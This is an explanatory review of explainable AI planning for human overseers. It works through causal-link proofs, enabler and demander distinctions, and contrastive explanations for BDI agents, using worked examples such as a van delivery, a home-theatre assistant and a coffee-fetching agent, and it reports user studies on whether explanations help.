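# Explaining AI planning decisions to human overseers: explanation types and their limits

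## Plans, planners and the questions overseers ask

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action in advance. A planner takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and the desired result, and returns a plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control, and search and rescue among the uses of automated planning. In such settings, a person usually remains responsible for what happens. This person, the overseer, must approve, monitor or correct the system's plan.

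Overseers tend to have their own ideas about what should be done, and these usually prompt their requests for an explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) trace the need for explanations to a mismatch between the plan and what the user expected. Explainable planning is the research field that tries to answer these requests. Its early advocates thought planners would be easier to explain than neural networks because a planner works from an explicit model that people can read. This advantage is limited. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue that manipulating symbols is hardly enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable.

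### A three-action plan

A van and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to reach a clinic. A planning model describes this problem in terms of states, actions and a goal. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment; any fact missing from the set counts as false. An *action* is a named step that changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is the set of facts that must hold at the end. These definitions follow *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026). Each action also has a *cost*, measured here in minutes. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions true immediately before it happens.

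| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the parcel at the depot | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van | parcel at depot | 2 |
| 2. Drive from the depot to the clinic | van at depot | van at clinic | van at depot | 15 |
| 3. Unload the parcel at the clinic | van at clinic, parcel in van | parcel at clinic | parcel in van | 2 |

The initial state is {van at depot, parcel at depot}. Loading changes the state to {van at depot, parcel in van}, driving changes it to {van at clinic, parcel in van}, and unloading changes it to {van at clinic, parcel at clinic}, which contains the goal. The plan takes 19 minutes. It includes loading because the parcel must be in the van before it can be unloaded. Researchers call a record of this dependence a causal link.

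### How planners find plans, and what they leave behind

Symbolic search finds a plan by trying sequences of named actions. In the initial state, the two possible actions are to load the parcel or to drive off without it. The planner computes the state that each action would produce and commonly selects which to pursue using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One standard way to get this estimate is to solve an easier version of the problem in which no action makes a fact false.

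After loading, the estimate is 17 minutes (drive, unload). After driving off empty, it is 19 minutes (drive back, load, unload). The second estimate omits the second trip to the clinic because, in the easier version of the problem, a van that has been at the clinic once counts as being there permanently. Adding the minutes already spent gives 2 + 17 = 19 for the first branch and 15 + 19 = 34 for the second, so the planner extends the first branch and reaches the goal two steps later. Some planners guarantee a plan with the lowest possible total, but many give up that guarantee to find a plan faster.

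Numerical optimisation works differently. Suppose the depot must move 100 parcels, *x* of them by van at 3 euros each and *y* by courier at 5 euros each, and the van holds 60. The problem is then:

minimise 3*x* + 5*y*, subject to *x* + *y* = 100, *x* ≤ 60, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0.

A solver can start from any allowed point, such as sending everything by courier for 500 euros. Moving one parcel from the courier to the van saves 2 euros, so the solver keeps moving parcels until the van is full. It stops at *x* = 60 and *y* = 40, at a cost of 380 euros.

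Search gives an explainer named actions, the facts each one needs and changes, and a tree of branches. With the optimiser, the explainer has only two numbers, some constraints and an objective. Nothing in the optimiser's problem has a precondition, and no step prepares for another. The closest it comes to a reason is that the van's capacity is an active constraint, with a multiplier of 2 euros for each extra place.

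Many real planners combine search with optimisation. For hybrid systems, which combine discrete switches with continuous quantities, Sarwar lists both heuristic search and mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Magazzeni, 2019) describes planners that search forward over actions and use linear programming to check the timing. If an overseer asks such a planner why the van loads first and why it leaves at 10:04, the first answer may have to come from the search and the second from the linear program.

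Specialists in optimisation have been slow to see a problem here. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) suggests this is because they already regard their models as transparent. It argues that handing over the model, or pointing to a proof that the algorithm is correct, is not a satisfactory explanation. In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni made a similar complaint about linear programming, which specialists understand thoroughly but whose results remain hard to explain without an appeal to authority.

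### Six questions

Fox and colleagues also listed the questions that much of the later work relies on. The list below gives each question in plain words, with their comments.

1. *Why is this action in the plan?* In a long plan the overseer may not see which later action depends on it. In one electricity network, the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network could meet the evening peak, by which time it would have lost the flexibility to make the change.
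2. *Why not a different action, one that I would have chosen?* An answer shows that the alternative leads to a flawed plan, or at least that the planner's own plan is no worse.
3. *Why is this plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?* Now the overseer has named the measure. If the planner minimised time and the overseer cares about money, the answer may simply be that the planner used a different yardstick.
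4. *Why can that not be done?* A precondition may be false at present, which is easy to report. Or the action may put the goal out of reach later on, which is much harder to show. Planners are poor at proving that no plan exists, and it is harder still to turn an exhaustive search into a short argument.
5. *Why is it necessary to replan now?* During an inspection an underwater vehicle observed, at time 215, that two waypoints were not connected. Its plan had it travelling between them at time 401. The explanation names both the changed fact and the later action that needs it.
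6. *Why is it not necessary to replan?* The overseer has seen something unexpected, such as a vehicle running late against a current, and wants to know why the plan still holds.

A question's wording doesn't always show what the overseer wants to know. Fox and colleagues point out that when the plan is short and easy to follow, someone who asks the first question most likely means the second. The second question is also ambiguous. In *Using Generic Subproblems for Understanding and Answering Queries in XAIP*, Lindsay considers an overseer who asks why truck 2 and not truck 1 loads a package, and reports that earlier researchers had found four readings of this kind of question. The overseer might, for example, want truck 1 to load the package at that moment, or at any point in the plan. Lindsay suggests that the question is really about which truck should deliver the package, but many models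 represent only single loadings and single moves, with no concept of an allocation or a route.

The list also omits questions about what the overseer could change to get a different result; all six are requests for justification. Fouilhé and colleagues interviewed the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and identified "how can this be achieved?" and "what if I insist on it?" as well as "why not?". In a pilot study, they found that lay users often struggled to form any question, so a system that depends on users asking good questions may rarely receive them.

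### What an explanation is about

An explanation of the van's plan could describe the model, the solution or the algorithm. In the model, nobody can unload a parcel that is not in the van. The solution takes 19 minutes and needs one trip. The planner's algorithm chose the first branch because 19 is less than 34.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) draws this distinction and connects it to who is asking. Developers debugging a planner need to see the algorithm. End users, including most overseers, generally care more about the model. This can be enough, because anyone who has the model can check a plan's properties without knowing how the planner found it. Magazzeni describes telling an overseer that one option had the better heuristic value as a "quick (and useless)" answer.

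An answer about the solution can also leave the overseer dissatisfied. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a planner controls two rovers and assigns a rock sample to Rover 0. If Rover 1 has to take the sample instead, the best plan the planner finds takes 63 time units rather than 53. That correctly answers "why not Rover 1?", but it does not explain why Rover 1 does all the work in the longer plan. The explanation is in the model, where Rover 0 cannot reach the soil sample and only Rover 1 has the camera needed for the photograph, so taking the rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do.

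### What makes an explanation good

Fox and colleagues ended their paper by admitting that there was no clear way to define a good explanation. This is partly because "good" can refer to several criteria, and an explanation can meet one and fail the others.

One test of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what determined the plan. "The van loads first because the parcel must not stand in the sun" is false, though easy to follow and reassuring, because the planner's model contains nothing about the sun. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that methods can produce such explanations when they learn which ones users find satisfying without checking them against the planner's model.

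An explanation drawn from the planning model leaves out the search that produced the plan. This matters little if the planner guarantees an optimal plan, because the model and the objective then determine the choice, except when plans tie. But if the planner stops at the first acceptable plan, it may be untrue that the alternative is worse, and the faithful answer to "why not this?" may be that the planner never evaluated the alternative.

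Another test is whether the overseer understands the explanation. The comparison of 19 with 34 is perfectly faithful, but someone who has never heard of a heuristic won't understand it. A more serious example is a formal certificate that a problem has no solution, which Chakraborti and colleagues consider useful to designers but too complicated for end users.

Finally, an explanation may not improve the overseer's decision, even if it is faithful and clear. If the road to the clinic is closed and nobody has updated the model, the overseer may still approve a delivery that will fail. An explanation that states the assumption ("this plan relies on the depot road") would help, because she could compare it with what she knows.

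People's reports of helpfulness are a weak guide to this last test. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 participants to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, each worth a number of points, not all of which would fit. One group could question the system in free text through a language model, and the other picked from fixed questions and received template answers. The free-text group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but the groups' plans did not differ significantly in average score (20.8 points for free text and 20.5 for fixed questions, out of a possible 27). The study used a single planning task, and both groups drew on the same computed explanations, so it compares two ways of delivering an explanation and cannot show how much either helps compared with no explanation. The researchers also did not measure whether the language model's summaries were correct, so participants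 could have rated unfaithful answers as helpful without the study detecting it.

### Symbols, or a second run of the solver

Some answers require the planner's vocabulary. For example, "Loading comes first because the parcel must be in the van before it can be unloaded" cites a precondition of unloading. This kind of answer isn't possible for the problem with 100 parcels, which has no preconditions.

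Other answers seem to require only changing the problem and solving it again. If an overseer asks why the van does not leave before loading, the planner can be made to start that way, and the best plan then takes 49 minutes instead of 19. If she asks why the van does not carry just 50 of the 100 parcels, the solver can add that requirement and return 400 euros instead of 380. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) builds an explanation service on this procedure, using the overseer's own planner and model on the ground that she would not accept an answer from any other. For numerical problems, *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) uses a sampling method that explains both the objective value and the decision variables and works with exact and approximate solvers.

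Someone still has to translate the overseer's question into a change that the solver can accept. The 2019 service handles problems written in PDDL2.1, a standard language for symbolic planning in which actions have names that a question can refer to. A numerical model may have only variables such as *x* and *y*. The central question is which kinds of answer depend on the planner's symbols and which need only the ability to solve the problem again. It therefore applies both to producing the answer and to understanding what the overseer asked.

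## Assembling a home theatre: explaining steps by preconditions and effects

A new home theatre has a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television, along with a box of cables and adapters. The owner wants to watch both satellite channels and discs, but the amplifier has many ports and each cable fits only some of them. A planner can work out where each cable goes, but the person connecting them may still wonder what a particular cable is for. That is the first of Fox and colleagues' questions: why is this action in the plan?

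Researchers at Ulm University built an assistant that helps people assemble a home theatre. It explains a step by giving a logical proof that connects the step to a goal, using the method from *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012).

### From a cable to a goal

*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes the assistant's planning model. A typical fact is "the amplifier has the blu-ray player's video signal". At the start, only the player has that signal. Each action plugs one piece of hardware into another. Its preconditions are that both ports are free and compatible, and that one piece already has the signal. Its effect is that the other piece has the signal too. One goal is for the television to have the blu-ray player's video.

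In the plan that the researchers showed to users, this signal passes through an adapter. Written out, the route takes five steps ("cinch" is the common German name for a round RCA plug):

| Step | Fact it makes true | What needs this fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plug the adapter into the blu-ray player | adapter has the signal | step 2 |
| 2. Plug the HDMI-to-DVI cable into the adapter | HDMI-to-DVI cable has the signal | step 3 |
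| 3. Plug the HDMI-to-DVI cable into the amplifier | amplifier has the signal | step 4 |
| 4. Plug the cinch cable into the amplifier | cinch cable has the signal | step 5 |
| 5. Plug the cinch cable into the television | television has the signal | the goal |

Each row is a causal link, made up of a *producer* (the step that makes a fact true), the fact itself, and a *consumer* (the later step, or the goal, that needs the fact). No step between the producer and the consumer may make the fact false. The assistant's planner creates these links as it works and accepts a plan only when every precondition has a link that no other step can break.

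Seegebarth and colleagues write a causal link as CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*), meaning that step *s* makes fact *p* true for step *s′*. They write Nec(*s*) for "step *s* is necessary in this plan". Two rules connect them:

- If CR(*s*, *g*, goal), then Nec(*s*). A step is necessary if it makes a goal fact true.
- If CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) and Nec(*s′*), then Nec(*s*). A step is necessary if it makes a fact true for another necessary step.

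To explain why the adapter is needed, the system has to prove Nec(step 1). Step 5 is necessary because it achieves a goal, getting the signal to the television. Step 4 is necessary because step 5 needs the signal in the cinch cable, and the same reasoning shows that steps 3, 2 and 1 are necessary. The system can then turn the proof into sentences with a text template for each rule. The user learns that the adapter passes the signal to a cable, the cable takes it to the amplifier, and another cable takes it from there to the television.

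Showing that a step's preconditions hold is a weaker explanation than the proof, which links the step to its purpose. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) describes a dialogue system that justifies actions by their preconditions. In an example with toy blocks, the planner can lift block A off block B because A is on B and nothing is on A. This shows that the move is possible, but someone who asked what the move is for would have to ask another question.

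### Explaining a step by the task it belongs to

An explanation with five links is manageable, but a plan with hundreds of steps can produce explanations with dozens. People usually describe such plans in terms of larger tasks, and the Ulm planner can too. It allows *abstract* steps, such as "connect the blu-ray player to the amplifier", which nobody can carry out directly. For each of these, the model contains one or more *methods*, ready-made partial plans for carrying out the step. Replacing an abstract step with one of its methods is called decomposition. Goal-plan trees, which some software agents use to choose between ready-made plans, have a similar structure.

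Seegebarth and colleagues record each replacement as DR(*s*, *m*, *s′*), meaning that step *s* entered the plan when the planner used method *m* to replace abstract step *s′*. If *s′* is necessary, so is *s*. An abstract step in the original task description is necessary by definition.

Suppose the task description asks for the player to be connected to the amplifier and the amplifier to the television. The system can then explain the adapter very briefly as part of connecting the player to the amplifier, which the task requires. This is correct but may not tell the user much. The method therefore lets an abstract step inherit causal links from its parts. Connecting the player to the amplifier inherits the effect "amplifier has the signal" from step 3, because a step outside the group needs it. The signal in the adapter is not inherited, because only steps inside the group need it. The system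 can now give an explanation of intermediate length, saying that the adapter helps connect the player to the amplifier so that the amplifier can pass the signal to the television.

Facts can be too detailed as well. In the researchers' example, a phone user emails a photo, and the goal consists of two facts: the photo is attached and the email is sent. A system limited to these facts might tell the user to send the photo because the goal is to attach it to an email. The researchers therefore allow abstract facts such as "photo transferred", which is true if the user has attached the photo and sent an email, printed it and sent a fax, or attached it and sent a multimedia message. The system can then explain that the user sends the photo to transfer it, an explanation the researchers call plausible but trivial.

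Explaining the order of steps requires one more kind of record. In the van plan, loading comes before driving, although neither step makes a fact true for the other. Loading needs the van to be at the depot, and driving makes that fact false, so a planner that detects this threat orders driving after loading. The system built by Seegebarth and colleagues records such decisions, so it can also explain an ordering that no causal link accounts for.

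### What the proof guarantees

The researchers tested the method on a plan with 26 ordinary steps and 21 abstract ones, giving the system two seconds per step to find as many explanations as possible. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, with an average of 961, and finished the search in time for 37 of the 47 steps. Finding an explanation is easy because every step entered the plan for a recorded reason, so any chain of reasons eventually reaches a goal or the original task. Choosing which explanation to give is harder, and the researchers suggest considering its length, its level of detail and whether the user knows the steps it mentions. They leave the measure itself to future user studies.

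If the planner is sound, all of these proofs are correct, but only relative to the planning model. Seegebarth and colleagues' conclusion that a user "can always feel certain about the explanations she is given" is therefore too strong. If the model wrongly describes the adapter as compatible with the player, the system will still prove that the adapter is necessary.

Calling a step "necessary" here also means only that removing it would break this particular plan. Another plan might not need the adapter, perhaps because it uses a different cable. Someone who asks "why the adapter?" because she has a better cable is asking for a comparison of the two plans, which the proof doesn't contain.

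### The assistant and its user study

The assistant gives one instruction at a time, with photographs that highlight the relevant ports. *A Planning-Based Assistance System for Setting Up a Home Theater* (Bercher, Richter and colleagues, 2015) describes a mobile version in which the user can respond to an instruction with "Why should I do this?" or "The cable is broken!". For a cable between the satellite receiver and the amplifier, the explanation is that the cable carries the receiver's audio.

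When a cable breaks, the assistant uses causal links to check whether it needs a new plan. It looks at the links from completed steps to steps not yet carried out. If the break affects none of the facts on those links, the rest of the plan still works. This is the case when the broken cable is a spare. A fault in the adapter between steps 1 and 2, however, removes a signal that step 2 needs. The same check helps answer two more of Fox and colleagues' questions, why replanning is necessary and why it is not.

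To test whether explanations help, Bercher and colleagues asked 59 people to connect the home theatre. Everyone followed the same fixed sequence of instructions, which the researchers presented as an interactive system. They randomly assigned 29 participants to receive only the instructions and 30 to also receive two unrequested explanations at fixed points. Afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale how certain they were that their setup met the requirements.

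The researchers expected explanations to increase certainty, but average certainty was 4.66 without explanations and 4.50 with them, which was not a significant difference. Overall ratings of the system were also slightly, but not significantly, lower with explanations (25.8 against 27.4 out of 30). Bercher and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to care about an argument for the setup, since they could switch the devices on and see whether it worked. They also suspect that unrequested explanations annoyed some participants and made others think the experimenters were trying to trick them.

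The study was not a strong test of explanations, because certainty was already close to the maximum without them and many participants were highly educated. It also measured certainty, which is the wrong measure for an overseer. Some participants said they were certain even though they had forgotten to connect some of the cables. A useful explanation would have led them to notice a gap in the chain and become less certain, and the researchers would have counted this as a failure. They still conclude that explanations appear to be an important and beneficial feature. This conclusion has little support, since only five comments concerned the quality of the explanations, and four of those were positive.

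### Recovering causal links from a finished plan

Many planners do not record causal links. A planner that searches forward from the initial state, like the one in the van example, returns only a list of actions. Stulp, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics*, describe how to recover the links afterwards:

1. Start with the facts in the goal.
2. For each fact, go backwards through the plan until you reach an action that makes it true. Record a link from that action. If there is no such action, the fact was true from the start.
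3. Do the same for the preconditions of the last action, then for those of the action before it, and continue to the beginning of the plan.

In the van plan, the procedure traces the goal "parcel at clinic" back to unloading. Unloading requires the van to be at the clinic, which traces back to driving, and the parcel to be in the van, which traces back to loading. The preconditions of driving and loading were all true at the start, so the procedure ends.

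The search back from a precondition should stop at the nearest producer, the most recent earlier action that made it true. If the van returns to the depot after its delivery to collect a second parcel, the second loading depends on the return journey, because "van at depot" was true at the start but the first trip made it false. A procedure that linked every action to every later action with a matching precondition would miss this.

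Stulp and colleagues used the recovered links on Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. In their example, the robot must clean a solar panel on a mock Martian solar farm by unlocking the panel, rotating it, locking it again, grasping a wiper and wiping. If someone presses a button while the robot is rotating the panel, it names the action. At a second press, it explains that the panel must be aligned so that the robot can wipe it, and that wiping will make it clean. At a third, it answers, "I don't know. Nobody told me". The robot can't explain the goal itself, because the goal comes from outside the planner and the plan contains no reason for it.

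An action may have several outgoing links, and the robot has to choose one. It uses the first effect in the action's description, on the assumption that modellers usually list the main effect first. Two models that differ only in the order of their effects can therefore lead to different explanations of the same plan.

The Ulm planner built the plan using its links, so an explanation based on them describes part of how the plan was built. A link recovered from a forward-search planner's output correctly describes what an action contributes to the plan, but it is not evidence of why the search selected that action.

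### A refilled fridge and other misleading links

Systems often phrase a causal link as "the robot does A in order to make *p* true, which enables B". Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, argue that this can produce bad explanations even when all the links are correct.

Their main example is a robot that has to serve a cola and keep one in the fridge, which holds only one can. The robot serves the cola and then refills the fridge. Serving empties the fridge, and an empty fridge is a precondition of refilling it, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. The usual wording for such a link produces "The robot serves cola to achieve there being no cola in the fridge, which enables refilling it." This explanation presents a side effect that the robot has to repair as the purpose of serving.

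Preferring links that lead straight to a goal would help in this case, since serving the cola is a goal. Lindner and Olz show that this doesn't always work. Suppose the robot's goal is to be paid, and payment requires serving the cola. Serving now has two links to later actions, one to payment and one to refilling. Neither leads directly to a goal, so the links don't distinguish the intended effect from the side effect.

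Explanation is also difficult when two actions achieve the same goal. Suppose a robot has to serve coffee, serve water and make sure that its guest has something to drink. Either drink satisfies the third goal. People would probably say that the coffee is the drink and the water comes with it, but the planning model doesn't include that custom. The recovery procedure attributes the third goal to whichever drink the robot serves last, so swapping the two actions changes the explanation even though the plan works in either order.

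Causal links can also miss a cause altogether. Suppose a robot violates a social norm by passing too close to a person, then apologises. The model requires the robot to finish with no uncompensated violations, and apologising removes them. Causal links cannot capture the obvious explanation, that the robot apologises because it passed too close. A robot can apologise without a reason, so the violation is not a precondition of the apology, and no causal link connects the two actions. The threats that Seegebarth and colleagues record would explain why the apology comes second, since an apology made before the violation would not compensate for it, but not why the robot apologises.

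Shortening a chain can reverse its meaning when some actions in the plan repair the effects of others. If switching on a coffee machine lets the robot press a button, and pressing the button produces coffee, it is reasonable to say that the robot switches on the machine to get coffee. Shortening the fridge example in the same way gives "serving cola achieves there being cola in the fridge", which is false. The home-theatre assistant avoids this problem because every link in its chain carries the same signal towards the same place.

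### Enablers and demanders

Lindner and Olz distinguish facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. They call the second kind *demanders* and identify them with a counterfactual test.

In a plan A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁, a fact *e* that is true just before action Aₜ is a *demander* of Aₜ if, had *e* been false at that moment, the goal could have been reached using only the actions after Aₜ, in their existing order and possibly with some left out. Changing that one fact would have made Aₜ unnecessary. A precondition of Aₜ that fails this test is a *proper enabler*. The definition also covers negative facts, such as "there is no cola in the fridge".

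In the fridge example, the plan has two actions, serving and refilling. Just before refilling, the guest has the cola and the fridge is empty. If there had been a cola in the fridge at that point, both goals would already hold and the robot could stop. The empty fridge is therefore a demander of refilling. It is also a precondition of refilling, but calling it an enabler would leave out that it is the reason refilling is needed.

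Before the robot serves the guest, there is a cola in the fridge and the guest has none. If the fridge were empty, the robot could only refill it, which would not give the guest a drink. The cola in the fridge is therefore a proper enabler of serving. If the guest already had a cola and another were still in the fridge, the robot would have nothing to do. The guest's not having a cola is therefore a demander of serving.

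The explanation can now use different verbs: the cola in the fridge *enables* serving, and serving empties the fridge, which *requires* refilling. The test also covers the apology, because a demander does not have to be a precondition. If there had been no violation after the robot passed the person, the robot could have reached its goal without apologising, so the violation demands the apology.

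The distinction also depends on the goal. Suppose a robot carries a chair from an office into a hallway. The chair's being in the office merely enables the action if the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, but requires the action if the goal is to get the chair out of the office. A list of causal links would include the chair's initial location as a precondition in both cases.

Lindner and Olz applied the method to a robot that asks someone to open a laboratory door, goes through, and asks someone to close it again. Computing the links and the sentences for this three-action plan took 120 milliseconds, but they expect the effort to grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Recovering causal links takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete. This is difficult because any combination of later actions can be left out, and 20 later actions give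 just over a million combinations. But the test doesn't have to search for new actions, unlike methods that change a controller's problem and solve it again.

The problem of the served drink remains unsolved, and Lindner and Olz think solving it requires broader knowledge of the world, such as the custom of serving coffee with a glass of water. They also have no rule for deciding when it is safe to shorten a chain, so they cannot yet summarise long plans reliably. They demonstrated the system but did not test it on users, so it is unclear whether people find "requires" and "enables" more helpful than the usual wording.

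### What the method needs from a planner

Explaining a step by its causal links requires discrete, named actions, because each link connects one action to another and the explanation has to name both. The solution to the problem with 100 parcels is only two quantities, so there is no plan to trace backwards.

When a model contains only true-or-false facts, the backward procedure can miss the purpose of a step. Suppose a robot needs its battery at 80 per cent for its next task. It starts at 30 per cent and makes two charging stops, each adding 25 percentage points. If the model represents the requirement as the fact "battery at 80 per cent or more", only the second stop makes it true, so the procedure finds no purpose for the first, although the robot needs both. True-or-false facts also leave out differences of degree. In the home-theatre model, a television either has the video signal or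 does not, so explanations cannot cover differences in picture quality between cables.

Lindner and Olz explicitly assume that a plan has no superfluous steps, and Stulp and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they say that every chain of links reaches the goal. Planners that stop at the first acceptable plan can violate it. In the 49-minute version of the delivery, for example, the van drives to the clinic empty, returns, loads the parcel and sets off again. Loading requires the van to be at the depot, and the last action before loading that put it there is the return journey. The return journey requires the van to be at the clinic, which leads back to the first trip. The resulting explanation is that the van drives to the clinic so that it can drive back and load the parcel.

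Checking the steps one at a time would not expose the mistake, because removing only the first trip or only the return journey breaks the plan. Removing both saves 30 minutes. The demander test also fails here. Loading, driving and unloading are enough to deliver the parcel, so the van could skip the first trip whatever the weather. Yet if it is raining, the test counts the rain as a demander of that trip.

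## A coffee-fetching agent: explaining actions by goals, beliefs and preferences

Causal links don't show the options that the planner rejected. Some software agents choose between ready-made plans at fixed points in their programs. To explain one of their actions, a system can look up the choices that led to it and check which options were available at the time.

### Agents that select their plans

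A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores three kinds of data, labelled with words borrowed from everyday psychology. Its *beliefs* are statements about the world that can be incomplete or wrong. Its *desires* are the goals it could pursue, and its *intentions* are the goals it has committed to.

In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari describe how agents written in AgentSpeak, a well-known agent programming language, decide what to do. An agent has a set of plans, each with a trigger, a condition, and a body of actions and subgoals. When an event triggers several plans, the agent discards those whose conditions do not match its beliefs, commits to one of the remaining plans, and works through that plan's body.

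According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), most BDI systems use pre-determined sequences of actions for their plans. The planner in the van example works out for itself that loading comes before driving, whereas a BDI agent would usually follow an order that a programmer wrote.

BDI agents interest explanation researchers because people explain one another's behaviour in similar terms. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who was there. The psychologist Bertram Malle identified a further kind of reason, which he called a *valuing*, meaning a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, builds an explanation method on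 beliefs, desires and valuings, with valuings represented as preferences between options.

### The coffee tree

A goal-plan tree shows the ways a BDI agent can reach a goal. Its lowest nodes are actions, which have preconditions and effects. The nodes above them are goals, of two main types. A "do all" goal requires all of its children, often in a fixed order. A "choose one" goal requires only one, and each child can have a condition that must hold before the agent may choose it.

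In the example used by Winikoff and colleagues, an agent wants coffee at a university:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do all, in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do all, in order)
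    - Go to Ann's office
    - Get a coffee pod
    - Get coffee from Ann's machine
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do all, in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee

The kitchen coffee is bad but free, Ann's is good and free, and the shop's is very good but expensive.

The agent runs the tree from the top. At a "choose one" goal, it picks an option whose condition it believes to be true, and at a "do all" goal, it works through the children. If an action fails, the agent returns to the nearest "choose one" goal above it and tries another option. For example, if Ann leaves for a meeting before the agent reaches her office, the agent can go to the shop instead.

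### Six reasons for getting a card

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through a case in which Ann is out. The agent has its own card and some money, and a colleague could lend it another card. It gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

The algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree:

1. *Goals.* It collects the goals above the action. It skips "choose one" goals because the option chosen is more informative: "I wanted kitchen coffee" says more than "I wanted coffee".
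2. *Beliefs that made the action possible.* It collects the preconditions of the action and of any earlier actions, along with the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it. It leaves out any precondition that an earlier step was bound to achieve. An explanation of getting shop coffee, for example, would not mention being at the shop, because going there always comes first.
3. *Beliefs that ruled out other options.* At each "choose one" goal above the action, it looks for options whose conditions were false.
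4. *Preferences.* At the same goals, it looks for options that were open but not taken, and records that the agent preferred the option it chose.

The result is a set of six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from | Kept if the asker adds "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | goal above the action | no |
| It had its own card | precondition and condition of the action | yes |
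| A staff card was available | condition on getting kitchen coffee | no |
| Ann was not in her office | option ruled out | no |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | open option not taken | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | open option not taken | no |

Explanations from the earlier method also included failed attempts, such as having tried Ann's office first, and links between actions, such as paying in order to get the coffee. Winikoff's 2026 version uses only goals, beliefs and preferences.

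Step 4 infers the agent's preferences from its behaviour. The shop was open and the agent went to the kitchen, so the algorithm concludes that it preferred the kitchen. This adds little for someone who wants to know why anyone would prefer bad coffee. Answering that requires extra information about each option in the tree. Winikoff and colleagues label the options with quality, cost and distance, so the agent can explain that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

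An inferred preference can also be false. If the agent's software takes the first available option on a list, saying that it preferred the kitchen misreports how it chose. Winikoff's trees have a separate type of "choose one" goal for ordered lists, and for these goals the algorithm reports only that the earlier options were unavailable. The explanation is therefore faithful only if whoever drew the tree gave each goal the right type.

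### Asking about a particular alternative

Researchers call the alternative an asker has in mind a *foil*. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation. The algorithm removes goals that the action and the foil share, along with the conditions attached to those goals. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the asker is querying the first action that surprised her. Finally, it ignores any choice made above the point in the tree where the branches to the action and the foil divide.

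For the question "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the branches divide at "get a staff card". They share everything above that point, so the remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the foil. If the asker says "instead of going to the shop", the branches divide at the top of the tree, and under the same rules all six factors remain, including Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, although neither has anything to do with the shop. If the asker doesn't name a foil, the algorithm combines the answers for every valid foil, which in this example again gives all six factors.

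The definition of a valid foil is also narrow, because the action and the foil must both be possible first steps of competing options. Going to the kitchen is the second step of getting kitchen coffee, so it has no valid foil in this tree. But an overseer might notice nothing odd until the agent walks past the shop. She would then ask about the walk, but the decision she is questioning came one step earlier, when the agent got the card.

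The method compares conditions and preferences in the tree. Unlike methods that replan, it does not work out what would have happened under the foil.

### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. He based their shape on a previously published tree with 22 nodes. For each action in each tree, he compared the sizes of the full and contrastive explanations for every valid foil. Once the full explanation exceeded ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size, so the difference grew as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics problem.

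A contrastive explanation can't be longer than the full one, because the algorithm produces it by removing factors, so the experiment measured only how much shorter it was. The conditions in the random trees were arbitrary labels, so the results don't show whether the remaining factors are the ones a person would need.

### Which reasons people prefer

Before the 2026 study, two surveys had asked people to rank different combinations of factors. In the first, 109 people ranked explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour. The two highest-ranked explanations both included preferences, and one also included beliefs.

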